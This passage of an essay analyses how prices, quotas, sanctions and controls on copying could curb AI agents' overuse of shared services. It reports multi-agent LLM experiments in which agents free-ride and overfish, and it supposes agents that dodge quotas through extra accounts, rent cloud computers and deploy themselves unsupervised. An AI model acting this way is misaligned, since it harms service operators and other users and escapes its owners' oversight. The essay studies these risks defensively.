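Without policing, competitiveness evolves to 1 − *r*, where *r* is an individual's relatedness to its group, counting itself. In random groups of five, *r* is 0.2, so competitiveness settles at 0.8 and the group produces a fifth of what it could. Policing can spread from zero if *r* is less than 1 − *c*, where *c* is the share of the maximum payoff that each individual loses to complete policing. If *c* is 0.1, complete policing leaves everyone with 0.9 of that maximum instead of 0.2.

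Policing can help most among non-relatives, because close relatives already hold back for one another's sake. Wasps seem to fit this prediction. According to *The evolution of competition and policing*, they police most in groups whose members are least related.

This may not apply to a website with a thousand unrelated users, because the formula treats the cost of policing as a fraction of what an individual has. Policing therefore costs almost nothing in a ruined group, where everyone has almost nothing. But the owner of an AI agent may have plenty of other income, and would pay the full cost of policing for about a thousandth of the benefit.

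Frank's 2003 paper suggests that the individuals with the most resources might do most of the policing instead, because it takes a smaller share of what they have. Hosts can also suppress competition among the microbes that live in them. A website's operator is in a similar position to a host and can set up a queue that gives each user the same share of capacity, so an aggressive agent gains nothing by asking more often. However, the operator must be able to tell which requests come from the same user, and the crawlers that visit kernel.org spread their requests over millions of connections.

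### Will agents enforce rules on one another?

Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play a fifteen-round public goods game. In each round, each agent joined a group with or without sanctions and contributed up to 20 tokens. The game increased each group's contributions by 60 percent and divided the total equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, each agent got another 20 tokens to keep or spend. Each token spent either gave another agent one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment.

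If all seven join this group, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing instead of 20. It would lose 18 if each of the other six spent one token on punishing it, so six tokens are enough to deter a single free rider. But each of the six would prefer that the others punish, which makes punishment a public good as well.

Copies of Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in a similar experiment, and almost always chose the group with sanctions. Copies of o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length, contributed 5.4 and mostly avoided sanctions. Copies of o3-mini on its medium setting always chose the group with sanctions but contributed only 11 tokens, so having sanctions available was not enough to ensure high contributions. All the models rewarded more than they punished, whereas people did the opposite. Rewarding takes more resources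 because agents must keep doing it, while a credible threat of punishment uses none as long as everyone contributes.

Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily make models more cooperative. The models are old, and two of the reasoning models had only one run each, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. But the conclusion fits the fishing example, where agents that know which month is the last, and reason correctly from that, take everything in the first month.

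Agents can also make rules together. In Rehm's fishery, they could propose laws as short computer programs, which took effect automatically if a majority approved. When the lake was plentiful, the group lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving in 75 percent of runs with laws and 52.5 percent without them. This difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. When the lake could not feed everyone, laws raised the figure only from 0 to 2.5 percent.

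Catch limits were the most common proposal, and 35 percent of them passed. In the shrinking lake, though, limits could not save every agent. The agents often proposed removing a member but rarely approved it. In a separate test of one such law, 8 percent of votes favoured it when a preview named the agent it would remove, compared with 55 percent when the removal would come only in a later crisis.

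Two changes raised survival without starvation in the shrinking lake to 27.5 percent. One was letting the models reason for longer, and every group that survived this way removed members. The other was starting with a reserve of 100 units, which let nearly all the surviving groups keep all five agents. Foresight therefore helped when agents could turn it into a binding rule, though the rule was sometimes harsh.

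Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, found that elected leaders more than doubled survival time in another version of GovSim and raised the group's welfare by 55 percent. Leaders proposed a policy and reported on the catches, but each agent still decided how much to take.

None of these three experiments copied the highest-earning agents, so they do not show whether obedience would last under selection. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) warn that cooperation may evolve among the few strategies a researcher has chosen and then break down when a new one appears. Voting for a catch limit and then fishing through a second account would be such a strategy.

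### Prices and quotas

A price can discourage overuse without anyone having to decide who is guilty. In the earlier example of a service with a thousand users, an aggressive agent finished one extra job but made the users lose ten in total. If the operator charged the value of ten jobs for the extra load, the agent's owner would lose money, and selection would favour restraint even in a large anonymous pool. An urgent task worth fifteen jobs could still go ahead because its value would exceed the charge.

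A quota limits use directly, so it is safer than a price when the operator knows how much use the resource can sustain but not how much users would pay. A price set too low lets overuse continue. But the operator must lower the quota when the resource shrinks, as the 10-ton limit on the lake shows. Users can also get around a per-account quota by opening more accounts, which would not reduce what they pay under a per-request price.

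A price affects selection only if whoever chooses the agent pays it. If a company pays the bill centrally and each team picks the fastest agent, the teams will keep choosing agents that use a lot of resources. The price also has to be high enough to change their choice. Instead of charging money, kernel.org makes browsers solve puzzles that use computation, and many crawlers simply solve them. Human visitors' devices have to solve them too, and the host earns nothing.

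Charging for the wrong thing can select for unwanted traits. When Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for every token, the agents became cheaper but much less accurate. A fee per request would favour agents that bundle their requests, use outdated copies or guess instead of checking. Suppose one agent sends 100 requests that each take a second of processor time, and another sends a single request that takes 500 seconds. With a fee per request, the second agent pays a hundredth as much for five times the load. Charging for processor time would solve that problem, but agents would still pay less if they guessed instead of checking.

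### Controls on copying

Prices and quotas work only for agents whose owners can be made to pay the price or obey the quota. Rana and Singh's proposed rules for releasing powerful agent systems would also help prevent agents from spreading without an owner. The rules would bar an agent from renting cloud computers on its own or deploying itself without supervision. It would have to run in an isolated environment, with independent records of its riskier actions, and pass shutdown tests chosen in advance. Each variant would carry a revocable digital signature.

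They consider this urgent because some agents can already rewrite their own prompts, skills and memories as they work, as in the Continual Harness system. Müller and colleagues also call for precaution, citing the Rio Declaration's principle that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

Most of these rules would do little about overuse by domesticated agents. Signatures could help, though, because they would let a website identify which configuration to charge or block.

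Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of their conditions are yes-or-no rules. They do not specify how much an agent may change itself before it needs stricter control, and they say little about who would enforce the rules. Any control that catches only some offenders also favours those best at evading it.

### Who would enforce each measure?

| Measure | Who would have to enforce it | What would show that it works |
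|---|---|---|
| Training for foresight | Developers | Farsighted agents hold their own in populations that include short-sighted ones |
| Equal shares and quotas | The operator of the service | Aggressive agents get no more than others, even if they open new accounts |
| Prices | The operator, with a way to bill owners | Load stays low without a loss of accuracy or a shift to free services |
| Sanctions among agents | The agents themselves or their owners | Agents that punish do not lose ground to those that leave it to others |
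| Signatures | Developers, and services that refuse unsigned agents | Blocked configurations become rarer and do not return under new names |
| Limits on self-copying | Cloud companies, under the supervision of governments | Test agents fail when they try to rent computers or deploy themselves |

Operators have the clearest incentive to act, since they pay for the overload, but small ones may lack the means. A service can bill its users fairly easily if they all have accounts. A site like SourceHut, which is meant to be open to all readers, would have to give up some of that openness or find a way to charge programs but not people.

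An operator with many servers could test a price by introducing it on some of them, chosen at random. Charging randomly chosen users on the same server would give misleading results, because the other users could take up the capacity that charged users left free. A lower load in the first week could mean only that existing agents had cut back. To find out whether selection also favours lighter use, the operator would need to wait months for users to copy and change their agents, then compare which configurations had spread on servers with and without the price.
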